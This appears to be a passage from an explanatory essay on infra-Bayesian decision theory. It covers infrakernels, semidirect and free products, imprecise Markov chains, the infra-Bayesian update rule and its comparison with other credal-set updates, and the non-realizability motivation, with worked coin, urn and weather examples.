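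The icy road is a Markov kernel, because nLab's definition only requires the probabilities to depend measurably on the input, which allows jumps. Kosoy and Appel note that ordinary kernels meet their first and third conditions automatically, so continuity is the only condition left to check. An infrakernel therefore generalises a continuous (Feller-continuous) Markov kernel, not every Markov kernel. The difference disappears on finite spaces.

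They also define a distance between infradistributions and add a fourth condition, which ensures that, over any compact set of inputs, ignoring a-measures with very large guaranteed payoffs changes little. They show that the four conditions together are equivalent to a single requirement, that an infrakernel be a bounded continuous function from inputs to infradistributions.

### Pushforward and semidirect product

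If h is an infradistribution over inputs, the pushforward of h through K is the resulting belief about outputs:

K∗(h)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f)).

The arrow marks a function, so h here values the payoff that gives K(x)(f) when the input is x. The semidirect product keeps the input as well and gives a belief about pairs:

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

The pushforward is the case where the payoff depends only on y. Ordinary kernels also have both operations. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025), which describes part of a library of computer-checked mathematics, calls them composition and composition-product.

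The formulas work backwards, but one can also read them as a game played forwards. Murphy, the imagined adversary, first chooses an a-measure (m, b) from h. Once x is known, he chooses an a-measure (m_x, b_x) from K(x), and this second choice can be different for every x. He makes the first choice knowing what he will do at the second. On a finite space, his two choices together give the payoff the value

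Σ m(x) [ m_x(f(x, ·)) + b_x ] + b, with the sum running over the inputs x.

For instance, suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, tomorrow is certain to be dry. If it lands heads, the belief about tomorrow is the one Gus held in the earlier example, where the second a-measure guarantees 0.4. A ticket on dry weather is worth 1 after tails and 0.4 after heads, so it is worth 0.7 before the toss. The a-measure that gives this value has a guaranteed payoff of only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, because Murphy can use Gus's second a-measure only after heads. The remaining 0.5 comes from tails.

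*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) uses a related construction in machine learning, a "credal Markov kernel", which assigns each input a closed convex set of distributions over labels. Combining this kernel with an ordinary distribution over inputs gives a set of joint distributions. Under the paper's assumptions, this set is itself a credal set, and some member of it attains the worst possible loss at every input at once. In terms of the game above, Murphy has no choice in the first stage and chooses separately for each input in the second.

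Pushforward also covers mixtures of hypotheses. Let the input n be the number of a hypothesis, K(n) the belief under that hypothesis, and h an ordinary prior over the numbers. Under the pushforward, the value of each payoff is then its average across the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. If h is a credal set instead, Murphy also chooses the prior from that set. Kosoy and Appel call the result an infraprior.

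### The order of choices

With ordinary probabilities, averaging over two independent steps in either order gives the same result. This is Fubini's theorem, and it can fail for infradistributions.

Let x be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let y be a number, 0 or 1, about which nothing is known. A ticket pays 1 if x = y. If Murphy chooses y after x, he always picks the other number, and the ticket is worth 0. If he chooses y before the toss, the coin matches his choice with probability 1/2, and the ticket is worth 1/2. In formulas,

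- x first: ½ min(1, 0) + ½ min(0, 1) = 0
- y first: min(½, ½) = ½

Kosoy and Appel define the direct product h₁ × h₂ as the semidirect product in which every row of K is the same infradistribution h₂. In the example, Murphy has the same options for y whatever x is, but he can still base his choice on x. The order of the product can therefore matter. The credal set for h₁ × h₂, where x comes first, includes every joint distribution in which the coin is fair, while the credal set for h₂ × h₁ includes only those in which y is also independent of the coin.

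The right order depends on what the unknown process can respond to. The value of 1/2 is reasonable if someone sealed y in an envelope before the toss, but no value above 0 is justified if someone writes y down after seeing the coin. The description "a fair coin and an unknown number" fits both cases.

Additive measures can also depend on order, but only when they are infinite. Vákár and Ong give an example that combines the length of a set of real numbers with a count of its members. The diagonal gets 0 in one order and a positive length in the other. They avoid this by using a better-behaved class of kernels, which includes all sub-Markov kernels. Infradistributions can depend on order even with only two outcomes at each stage.

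Kosoy and Appel also define a free product, in which order never matters. It is the least informative joint belief that fits the two separate ones. For two fair coins, it contains every joint distribution in which each coin is fair, as in the earlier example of coins with an unknown link. The ticket on x = y is worth 0 in either order. But the lower probability of "both land heads" is 0 under the free product and 1/4 under the direct product, so the free product can't represent the belief that two things are independent.

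### Ignoring an output

Suppose a person runs a process and then ignores its output. This shouldn't affect her beliefs about anything else. To test whether a kernel respects this, let the payoff be g(x), which depends only on the input. The semidirect product gives it the value

h(x ↦ K(x)(g(x))).

Once x is known, g(x) is a constant c, so the unused process leaves every value unchanged for every starting belief h exactly when K(x)(c) = c for all x and c.

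Each row of a Markov kernel sums to 1, so the expectation of a constant is that constant. This isn't true of the weather station's kernel, which after a dry day turns a guaranteed payment of 10 into 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if the payment doesn't depend on tomorrow's report.

This test is central to the theory of Markov categories, which treats probability abstractly, using processes that one can combine. Each process takes an input to an output, and one can copy or discard inputs and outputs. Di Lavore and colleagues call a process total if discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. In a Markov category every process is total. For distributions on a finite set, being total means that the probabilities sum to 1, which is the normalisation axiom.

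C-additive infrakernels also pass, because they satisfy K(x)(c) = c by definition. Kosoy and Appel prove that if every K(x) is C-additive, then forgetting y in h ⋉ K gives back h. This result covers all crisp infrakernels, so ignoring the next state of an imprecise Markov chain gives back the original infradistribution over the current state.

Other infrakernels can change the value of a bet even when their output is ignored. Normalisation fixes an infradistribution's values for only two constants, 0 and 1. If the belief about a process's output is min(2μ(f), 1), for example, certain payments of 0.5, 1 and 2 all have the value 1. When a person ignores that output, her tickets on events keep their values, but half a ticket can become worth as much as a whole one. Even a space with a single outcome has infinitely many infradistributions, though it has only one probability distribution. In this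 sense, normalisation is weaker for infradistributions than in Markov categories.

Di Lavore and colleagues drop the requirement that every process be total, because they want to treat an observation as a step like any other, and observations delete probability mass. They call the result a partial Markov category. In their example, one of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be pardoned, each with probability 1/3. A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed. The warden never names A, and chooses at random between B and C if A has the pardon. He names B.

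Before the warden answers, the combination "A has the pardon and the warden names B" has probability 1/6, and "C has the pardon and the warden names B" has probability 1/3. The observation removes every other combination, leaving a sub-normalised measure with a total of 1/2. Di Lavore and colleagues call this total the validity. Dividing by 1/2 gives A a probability of 1/3, the same as before the answer, and C a probability of 2/3. They trace many apparent paradoxes of this kind, including Newcomb's problem, to notation that leaves the underlying model implicit.

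They also prove a general version of the repair that adds a broken state. Letting each process in a suitable Markov category also end in an added failure outcome gives a partial Markov category. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), by Di Lavore and Román, applied an earlier version of the theory to evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own action as evidence.

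The two ways of weakening Ann's table thus have different costs.

| Rows of the table | Ignoring an output never matters | Order of independent steps never matters |
|---|---|---|
| probability distributions | yes | yes |
| sub-normalised measures | no | yes |
| credal sets, or C-additive infradistributions | yes | no |
| infradistributions in general | no | no |

### Naming the unknown choices

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when a program combines random choices with choices whose probabilities are unspecified. According to nLab's *nonlinear probability theory*, this combination leads to the same ideas as imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) look for a theory that has both properties in the table and in which programs obey the usual rules for "if … then … else".

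Their example uses a fair coin and urns that each hold an unknown mix of balls labelled "true" or "false". The first program draws one ball and tosses the coin. If the ball is labelled "true", the result is red. If it is labelled "false", the result is green after heads and blue after tails. The second program is the same, except that it uses a ball from one urn after heads and from a different urn after tails.

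The first program allows only certain red, an equal chance of green and blue, or a mixture of the two. The second also allows an equal chance of red and blue, or of red and green. Suppose red pays 1, green pays 2 and blue pays nothing. The first program is worth 1, because all the distributions it allows have an expected payoff of 1. The second is worth 0.5, because its worst case is red after heads and blue after tails.

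Liell-Cock and Staton show that a few innocent-looking steps turn the first program into the second:

1. Toss the coin before drawing the ball, since neither affects the other.
2. Move the draw inside the two branches, so that the program draws a ball after heads or after tails.
3. Rename the ball in the second branch.
4. Add an unused draw to each branch, so that both branches draw both balls.
5. Move the two draws back to the start of the program.

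Any theory that allows all these steps must treat the two programs as equal, although their credal sets differ. With credal sets, the first step fails because, once the coin has landed, Murphy can choose one ball for heads and another for tails.

They solve this by naming each unknown choice. Two draws with the same name come from the same urn and must agree, even if they appear in different branches. A program's meaning is then a table with one probability distribution for each way of settling the named choices. The first program has one name and two distributions, and the second has two names and four distributions. In step 3, renaming the ball no longer creates a new urn, so the derivation can't reach the second program. The rules about order and unused outputs hold again, as long as we keep track of the names.

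In the coin example, y needs one name if it is in the sealed envelope. The ticket on x = y then has an expectation of 1/2 however the choice is settled, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. If someone writes y after seeing the coin, y needs two names, one for each result of the toss. One of the four ways of settling these choices makes y differ from x every time, which gives the ticket an expectation of 0.

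Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining programs with names and then converting the result into a credal set never gives a larger set than converting each program first, so their method's bounds on the uncertainty are at least as tight. They also prove that the method keeps no more detail than necessary, since treating any further programs as equal would either treat different credal sets as the same or break the rules for combining programs.

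The tighter bounds are an advantage only if the modeller knows which unknown choices are the same. Infrakernels can also express this knowledge, if less directly. The modeller lets Murphy choose the urn's contents at the start and includes them in the state, so that later stages can depend on them but not change them. Liell-Cock and Staton's work covers only finite sets and credal sets with finitely many corners, and it has no counterpart to the guaranteed payoffs and unequal masses of a general infradistribution. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) have since axiomatised a variant of the theory in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, using diagrams that also allow conditioning.

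### Chains that run forever

Many problems have no last stage, so Kosoy and Appel extend the semidirect product to infinite sequences. Each stage has its own infrakernel, which can depend on everything that happened before it. To value a payoff that depends on the whole sequence, they stop after n stages, assume that the rest of the sequence takes the worst values within some compact sets, and then let n grow. If every infrakernel is C-additive, the values converge, the limit doesn't depend on the choice of compact sets, and forgetting everything after a given stage gives back the finite product up to that stage.

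C-additivity is known to be sufficient here, but not known to be necessary. Without it, adding irrelevant stages can change the value of a payment. Suppose each stage has the belief min(2μ(f), 1), and a payment of 0.1 depends on none of the stages. The first stage raises the payment's value to 0.2, the second to 0.4, the third to 0.8 and the fourth to 1, which is ten times the actual payment.

A second result concerns the long run. An ordinary Markov chain often settles into a stationary distribution, which another step of the chain leaves unchanged. Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart for credal sets under three conditions:

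1. The states have a distance between them that is never more than 1.
2. The infrakernel is crisp and leads from the set of states to itself.
3. For some constant c < 1, the credal sets K(x) and K(x′) are at most c times as far apart as x and x′ are, for all states x and x′.

Two credal sets are close in this sense if every distribution in each is close to some distribution in the other. Under these conditions, exactly one crisp infradistribution S satisfies K∗(S) = S, and any crisp starting belief converges to S under repeated application of K.

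The two-state chain meets the conditions. Let the distance between the states be 1. The intervals [0.2, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.7] are 0.3 apart in the required sense, so c = 0.3. The lower probability of being in state 1 changes as follows.

| Steps | From state 0 | From state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 0.2834 | 0.2915 |

The gap between the columns is multiplied by 0.3 at each step, and both columns tend to 2/7, or about 0.286. The upper probabilities tend to 4/7. The forecast for a distant day therefore hardly depends on today's weather, but it remains imprecise. The stationary belief is that the probability of a wet day lies between 2/7 and 4/7.

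A chain that always switches between its two states fails the third condition, because its two rows are as far apart as the states. If it starts in state 0, it alternates forever. It also has many stationary credal sets, including the distribution that gives each state 1/2 and the set of all distributions.

In 2008, before infra-Bayesianism, De Cooman and colleagues showed that an imprecise Markov chain with finitely many states converges to a unique invariant credal set from any initial one, under conditions they describe as quite unrestrictive. Kosoy and Appel's theorem also covers infinite spaces. Suppose a counter returns to 0 with probability 1/2 at each step, and otherwise stays where it is or rises by one, and nobody knows which. Any two rows share at least half their mass, so if the distance between any two distinct numbers is 1, the theorem applies with c = 1/2. In the long run,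 the probability that the counter is at 0 lies between 1/2 and 1, and the probability that it is at n or above is at most 2⁻ⁿ.

Both the kernel and the starting belief in the theorem are crisp, so it doesn't involve the guaranteed payoffs and unequal masses that distinguish infradistributions from credal sets. Kosoy and Appel also require crisp infrakernels in their version of a Markov decision process, where the next state depends on an agent's action as well as the current state. C-additivity would be enough to separate rewards already received from the worst-case calculation, but crispness also lets an agent factor out the discount on future rewards.

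## How should such beliefs change with evidence?

When Ann learned that it would not snow, she set her credence in snow to zero and rescaled the rest. The usual rule for credal sets extends this to every distribution in the set. It drops any distribution that gave the evidence probability 0 and applies Bayes' rule to each of the others, and the results form the new belief state. Kosoy and Appel rejected this rule, and its defects are why their a-measures have unequal masses and guaranteed payoffs.

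### Conditioning every member

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and says it isn't yellow. If the urn has no black balls, the ball must be red. If it has no yellow balls, the probability of red is still 1/3. Conditioning every probability distribution in the set therefore gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3.

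This evidence was certain if the urn had no yellow balls, but had a probability of only 1/3 if the urn had no black balls. The new credal set doesn't reflect this difference. Kosoy and Appel give an example with a much larger difference, where two distributions gave an observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. Someone with prior weights on the two would shift them by a factor of 50 in favour of the first. A credal set has no weights to shift, and dividing each member by its own total discards the probability it gave the observation.

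### Dilation

Evidence can also make a credal set less informative. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern discuss an example from the philosopher Roger White. Someone tosses two coins. The first is fair. The second has a black side and a grey side, and Hana, who must predict the results, knows nothing about its bias. Before she sees either coin, she is told either "heads if and only if black" or "heads if and only if grey".

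Suppose the second coin lands black with probability b, independently of the first. Then "heads and black" has probability b/2 and "tails and grey" has probability (1 − b)/2. After the first report, only these two possibilities remain, so the probability of heads is b. After the second report, it is 1 − b. Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, either report spreads Hana's credence in heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval, an effect called dilation.

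White considered dilation a decisive objection to imprecise credences. Hana knows that she will soon have no opinion about the first coin, and that she will have more evidence then than she has now. Under a principle called Reflection, she should defer to her known future credences, so she should give up her opinion immediately, although she knows that the coin is fair. Eva and Stern note that Reflection can be extended to imprecise credences in several ways, only some of which produce this conflict. Defenders of credal sets have identified conditions under which dilation doesn't occur, and some argue that dilation is a natural part of learning. In Hana's case, she learns that the first coin is tied to one she knows nothing about.

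Eva and Stern's own result weakens the objection in a different way. They consider only judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in p as in q", without numerical credences, and prove that weak norms for such judgements lead to a similar loss of opinion. They take no position on whether to give up one of these norms, but if they are right, dilation is not unique to sets of probabilities. An agent with a single distribution avoids it here because she must have an opinion about the second coin from the start, and if her credence in black is 1/2, neither report changes her credence in heads.

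Dilation does more harm when Hana has to act on it. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays 1 if the first coin lands heads, and a dealer will offer her 0.4 for it after the report. Before the report, she values keeping the ticket at 0.5. After either report, its worst-case value is 0, so she sells. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to 0.1 not to hear the report.

### Plans that reverse

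Hana's sale violates dynamic consistency, the requirement that a choice made after an observation match the plan made before it. The same thing can happen with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a person who goes by lower probabilities is offered a ticket on "black or yellow" or one on "red or yellow". She takes the first, because its lower probability is 2/3 and the other's is 1/3. She then hears that the ball isn't yellow, and the dealer lets her swap tickets for free. She swaps, because her ticket is now a bet on black, with a lower probability of 0, while the other is a bet on red, with a lower probability of 1/3. Since both tickets pay the same on yellow, she ends up with the same payoffs as if she had chosen "red or yellow" at the start, the ticket she considered worse.

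Kosoy and Appel use a small example to find out what information is missing. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a payoff from one of two environments. She doesn't know which environment she is in and assigns no probabilities to them.

| Environment | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | "heads" pays 1, "tails" pays 0 | "tails" pays 1, "heads" pays 0 |
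| REVERSE HEADS | "heads" pays 0, "tails" pays 1 | 0.5 whatever she says |

If she always says "tails", her expected payoff is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the policy guarantees 0.5. If she matches the coin, she expects 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so that policy guarantees 0.25. The other two policies guarantee 0.25 and 0. Under maximin, the best policy is to always say "tails".

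Now the coin lands heads. This had probability 0.5 in both environments, so conditioning on it does not favor either one. The word "heads" pays 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and "tails" pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each word has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

This tie becomes a reversal if saying "heads" after the coin lands heads yields 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, and matching the coin now guarantees 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case is 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent says "heads" and ends up with the policy that guarantees less.

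What she has lost is the payoff she would have received if the coin had landed tails. Had she said "tails" then, that branch would have contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her expected payoff in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If she keeps these two numbers, and leaves the mass on heads at 0.5 instead of rescaling it to 1, the original example gives:

| Choice after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
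|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the guarantees she calculated in advance. Each environment is now an a-measure with a mass of 0.5 and a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 or 0.25.

### The infra-Bayesian update

The general rule needs two functions besides the belief h. The likelihood L gives, for each outcome, the probability from 0 to 1 that it would produce the evidence. If the evidence is simply that an event occurred, L is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. The off-branch payoff g says what the agent receives if the evidence does not appear. To value a payoff f that she will receive if it does appear, she combines the two into one payoff,

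Lf + (1 − L)g,

and values this with her old belief. The raw update is therefore h(Lf + (1 − L)g). For an a-measure (m, b), it cuts the measure down to the part that fits the evidence and turns the rest into a guaranteed payoff:

(m, b) becomes (Lm, b + m((1 − L)g)).

Shifting and rescaling the raw update, so that payoffs of 0 and 1 after the evidence are worth 0 and 1, gives the infra-Bayesian update:

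(h | L, g)(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

In the coin example, write f_C and f_R for what the agent's choice pays after heads in COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The raw value is the smaller of 0.5f_C + 0.5 and 0.5f_R + 0.25. Payoffs of 0 and 1 have raw values of 0.25 and 0.75, so we subtract 0.25 and divide by 0.5. The updated value is

min(f_C + 0.5, f_R).

Saying "heads" is now worth 0 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5. Both environments have a mass of 1 again, but COPY has a guaranteed payoff of 0.5, because the agent would have done better there if the coin had landed tails. Murphy will choose COPY only if the agent's payoff after heads, not counting the guaranteed 0.5, is at least 0.5 lower there than in REVERSE HEADS. The agent started with an ordinary credal set, but after one observation no credal set can express her belief.

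The update is dynamically consistent, meaning that if the agent preferred one continuation to another before the evidence, it still does afterwards. The raw value of f is the value the agent would have given, before the evidence, to the plan "f if the evidence appears and g if it doesn't". Normalising subtracts the same number from every such value and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change their order.

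The proof assumes that g is the value her plan actually yields in the other branch. Suppose the agent had foolishly committed to saying "heads" if the coin landed tails. That branch then contributes 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so she should now say "heads". The coin and the environments have not changed, so her best response to what she sees depends on what she would have done if she had seen something else.

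On infinite spaces, h is defined only for continuous payoffs, so the combined payoff must also be continuous. This is not a problem for an agent that conditions on a finite history of discrete observations. For other evidence, a continuous likelihood can replace the event's sharp boundary.

### What g = 0 and g = 1 favour

An agent who doesn't care about the other branch might set g to a constant. Any constant would work with an ordinary probability distribution, but here the choice matters a lot.

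Take the urn again, with the evidence that the ball isn't yellow and payoffs between 0 and 1. Let t be the probability of black, from 0 to 2/3. The raw value of a payoff that is f_r on red and f_b on black is the minimum over t of

f_r/3 + t f_b + (2/3 − t)g.

If g = 0, yellow pays nothing, so Murphy wants the ball to be yellow. He sets t to 0, and the updated belief is that the ball is certainly red. If g = 1, he wants the ball not to be yellow, so he sets t to 2/3.

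| Update | Credence in red | Credence in black |
|---|---|---|
| every member conditioned | 1/3 | 0 |
| g = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In general, g = 0 gives the most influence to the members that assigned the evidence the lowest probability, and g = 1 to those that assigned it the highest. Kosoy and Appel consider g = 1 more sensible for an agent that doesn't care about the branch where the evidence did not occur, because it favors members that predicted the evidence well.

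The answers in the table make sense as guides to particular bets, but not as descriptions of the urn, since nobody should become certain of red on learning only that the ball isn't yellow. A person choosing between tickets on red and on black gets nothing if the ball is yellow, so her g is 0 and she should prefer red after updating. If she is instead choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", she gets 1 if the ball is yellow, so her g is 1 and she should prefer black. These are the two preferences that Ellsberg described, and with this update both persist after she learns that the ball isn't yellow.

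The update fails when its denominator is 0. The denominator is the value of receiving 1 if the evidence appears minus the value of receiving 0 if it appears, with g received otherwise in both cases. Kosoy and Appel describe it as the amount at stake, or how much the agent cares about that branch. For a credal set with g = 0, the denominator equals the lower probability of the evidence, so the update fails if any member gives the evidence probability 0. With g = 1 it equals the upper probability, so the update fails only if every member does. Member-by-member conditioning drops every distribution that gave the evidence probability 0, which is no problem when g = 1 because those distributions had little influence anyway.

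### How Bayes' rule returns

If h is a single probability distribution μ, it is linear, and the terms with g cancel:

(μ | L, g)(f) = μ(Lf) / μ(L).

This is the ordinary conditional expectation if the evidence is an event, and Bayes' rule if the outcomes are hypotheses. Ann could ignore the snowy branch because additivity separates its contribution from the rest.

Something similar happens with a prior over several infradistributions. Suppose hypothesis i has belief h_i and prior weight w_i, and let S_i be the denominator of its update, the amount at stake. Its raw value for f is a constant plus S_i times its updated value for f. Averaging over the hypotheses and normalising gives

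(h | L, g)(f) = Σ w_i S_i (h_i | L, g)(f) / Σ w_i S_i.

The agent can thus update each hypothesis separately and multiply its weight by S_i, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a weight by the probability of the evidence. A hypothesis with S_i = 0 drops out. Kosoy and Appel welcome this because it keeps a hypothesis under which the agent's actions no longer matter from paralysing her while they still matter under others.

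But S_i is a probability only in special cases, and it can favor ignorant hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis gives the evidence a probability of 0.4 and another is completely ignorant about everything, and each has a weight of 1/2. With g = 0, the ignorant hypothesis has S = 0 and drops out. With g = 1, it has S = 1, the same as a hypothesis that gave the evidence a probability of 1, and its weight rises to 5/7. This does less damage than it seems to, because under the ignorant hypothesis each option is worth its lowest payoff. If all the options have the same lowest payoff, the ignorant hypothesis adds the same amount to each, and the choice between them still depends only on the other hypothesis.

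If g stays the same, updating on L and then on L′ gives the same result as updating once on their product LL′, so it doesn't matter whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces.

### Other rules for credal sets

Economists had studied this problem decades earlier. In "Updating Ambiguous Beliefs" (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler also compare two options after an event by fixing what happens outside it and applying the original preferences. They single out two versions. In the one they call optimistic (g = 0), the agent supposes that she would have received the worst outcome if the event had not occurred, so she is glad it did. In the pessimistic one (g = 1), she supposes that she would have received the best outcome.

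They also study a maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the members of the credal set that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those on the evidence. When the credal set is the core of a convex capacity, this rule coincides with the pessimistic rule and with Dempster's rule for conditioning belief functions. The urn is such a case, and its row for g = 1 shows the result. Kosoy and Appel add a class of beliefs large enough to contain the updated belief for any g, so the agent can keep updating.

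A gentler rule, Alpha Cut, discards only the members whose probability for the evidence was less than some fraction α of the highest. With α = 1/2, news that the ball isn't yellow eliminates urns with fewer than 15 black balls, and red then has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. This takes prediction into account without keeping only the best predictors, but α is arbitrary, and the result can depend on how the evidence is divided, as it can under the maximum-likelihood rule. Suppose one member gives two successive observations probabilities of 1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 1. They do equally well over both observations, but an agent who cuts after each one, with α = 1/2, permanently discards the second member after the first observation.

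Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's "Recursive Multiple-Priors" (2003) keeps member-by-member conditioning but restricts it to rectangular credal sets. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for what the agent will observe next with other members' conditional probabilities for what follows. Murphy can then choose afresh at each stage, as in an imprecise Markov chain, and the value calculated backwards equals the value of the whole plan in advance, so the agent never reverses its plan.

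But making a set rectangular can lose information. In the urn, the probability that the ball isn't yellow and the probability that it's red given that it isn't yellow each range from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must allow every combination of these values, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The lower probability is now 0 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The agent therefore chooses "red or yellow" from the start and doesn't want to swap tickets after the news.

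The same thing happens in the coin example. Its rectangular version lets Murphy use REVERSE HEADS if the coin lands tails and either environment if it lands heads. Both "always tails" and "match the coin" then guarantee 0.25, so the agent is indifferent between them when she plans in advance, just as she is when she chooses later. This is the right model if the environment can change when the coin lands. If she is in one fixed environment throughout, the rectangular version loses a guarantee of 0.5 that she really had. Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information will arrive, so a set that is rectangular for one order may not be for another.

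In "Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors" (2007), Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep both the original credal set and the plan. Their rules apply Bayes' rule to a subset of the credal set, chosen so that the agent's plan remains optimal. The subset may depend on her preferences, the evidence, the options she had and the one she chose. If she took the ticket on "black or yellow" and then hears that the ball isn't yellow, she must value a ticket on black at least as highly as one on red. The largest set that achieves this contains every urn with at least 15 black balls, and it gives red and black a lower probability of 1/3 each. If she had preferred a ticket on red to one on black, she could keep every urn.

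Hanany and Klibanoff's updated belief is always an ordinary credal set, which makes it easier to interpret than a set of a-measures. However, their update only guarantees that the chosen plan stays optimal, while the infra-Bayesian update preserves the whole ranking of continuations, including those the agent never considered, as long as g stays fixed.

### Is the result still a belief?

In the standard theory, belief and preference are separate. A forecaster can announce a probability of rain without knowing whether her listeners are farmers or cricketers, and each of them can combine it with their own goals. The infra-Bayesian update makes beliefs depend partly on preferences. Two people with the same prior and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they stood to gain different things if other evidence had appeared.

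Hana's coins show how far this can go. Suppose she hears "heads if and only if black", and that under the other report she would have kept her ticket on heads. If the second coin was certain to land black, the first must have landed heads, and the other branch would have paid nothing. If it was certain to land grey, the first must have landed tails, and the other branch would have paid 1. The updated value of a payoff f is

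min(f(heads), f(tails) + 1).

A ticket on heads is therefore worth 1 and a ticket on tails is worth 0. By the usual definition, Hana now has a credence of 1 in heads, although she knows the coin is fair and has learned nothing that favours heads. If she had planned to hold a ticket on tails, she would have a credence of 1 in tails. If g is a constant from 0 to 1, she has a credence of 0 in both, so the new rule doesn't prevent dilation either.

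These numbers lead to the right decision. A ticket on heads under both reports is worth exactly 0.5 in advance, because a loss in one branch is offset by an equal gain in the other. Hana should keep the ticket, since its updated value of 1 is more than the 0.4 that the dealer offers, and so she avoids the sale that dilation would have led her to make. But the updated values measure how well a payoff fits with the rest of her plan, so calling them confidence in heads is misleading. Kosoy and Appel partly concede this when they describe the scaling factor for g other than 0 as a measure of caring, where the standard theory would have a probability.

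A defender can reply that neither the prior nor the likelihood depends on g. The agent can store these two as her beliefs and bring in g only when she has to decide. A forecaster could publish them and let each reader do the same. This restores the separation, but it leaves no single updated belief that every reader can use. Each reader needs the original credal set and the full evidence, whereas an ordinary probability would have summarised both.

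Another reply is that the separation may never have been part of the meaning of belief. It holds for probability distributions because additivity makes g cancel. An agent who values plans by their worst case can use a payoff in one branch to hedge against a loss in another, so the correct ranking of options in one branch may depend on what happens in the others. She can ignore the other branches and accept that her plans may reverse, or restrict herself to rectangular sets, or let her updated beliefs depend on her plan.

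The critic may still prefer the first course, and ask why an agent who has seen the coin should defer to a past self who hadn't. The same question applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties new beliefs to an old and partly subjective prior. The case for deferring is strongest when one designs a learning agent, because guarantees about its performance concern its expected payoff from the start, and an agent that abandons its plan halfway can lose them. The case is weaker when the past self has reason to trust her later self's judgement over her own, for instance because her later self has finished a calculation that she could not do. If her prior doesn't describe that calculation, no choice of g will determine how she should learn from it.

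## Why would an agent in an unknown or hostile environment give up additivity?

The weather examples assume that the list of possibilities is complete and that the weather doesn't react to anyone's plans. An agent in the real world often can't rely on either assumption, and most of the arguments for credal sets and infradistributions start from the failure of one of them.

### When the truth is not on the list

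Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The usual guarantee for Bayesian learning, that the agent eventually acts as if it had known the correct hypothesis all along, depends on this assumption. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy argue that realizability fails for any agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent is therefore too big to fit into its own hypothesis space, and compared this to the self-referential paradoxes of logic. For instance, a rival could run a copy of the agent's predictor and always print the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

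Without realizability, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, but it may be a bad one. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, warn that such an agent can become confidently wrong. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for it to model. It has two hypotheses, with equal prior weight:

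- Hypothesis A: every even bit is 0, and the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin.
- Hypothesis B: each even bit is 0 with probability 0.6, and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.99.

If the first 50 odd bits all happen to be 1, hypothesis A gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and B gives it 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. After 50 pairs, the odds in favour of B are about 5,500 to 1. The agent now values a ticket that pays 1 if the next even bit is 0 at only 0.6, although all 50 even bits so far were 0. Hypothesis A was right about the even bits, but the agent now gives it little weight because B predicted the odd bits better.

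Diffractor and Vanessa suggest hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, such as "every other bit is a 0". This hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences in which every even-numbered bit is certain to be 0. Mixtures of these distributions also have this property, so the set is a credal set. It gives "the second bit is 0" a lower probability of 1. The first bit could be either 0 or 1, so "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1" each have a lower probability of 0, although one of them must be true. An agent with this belief will pay up to 1 for a ticket on an even-numbered bit being 0 and nothing for a ticket on an odd-numbered bit.

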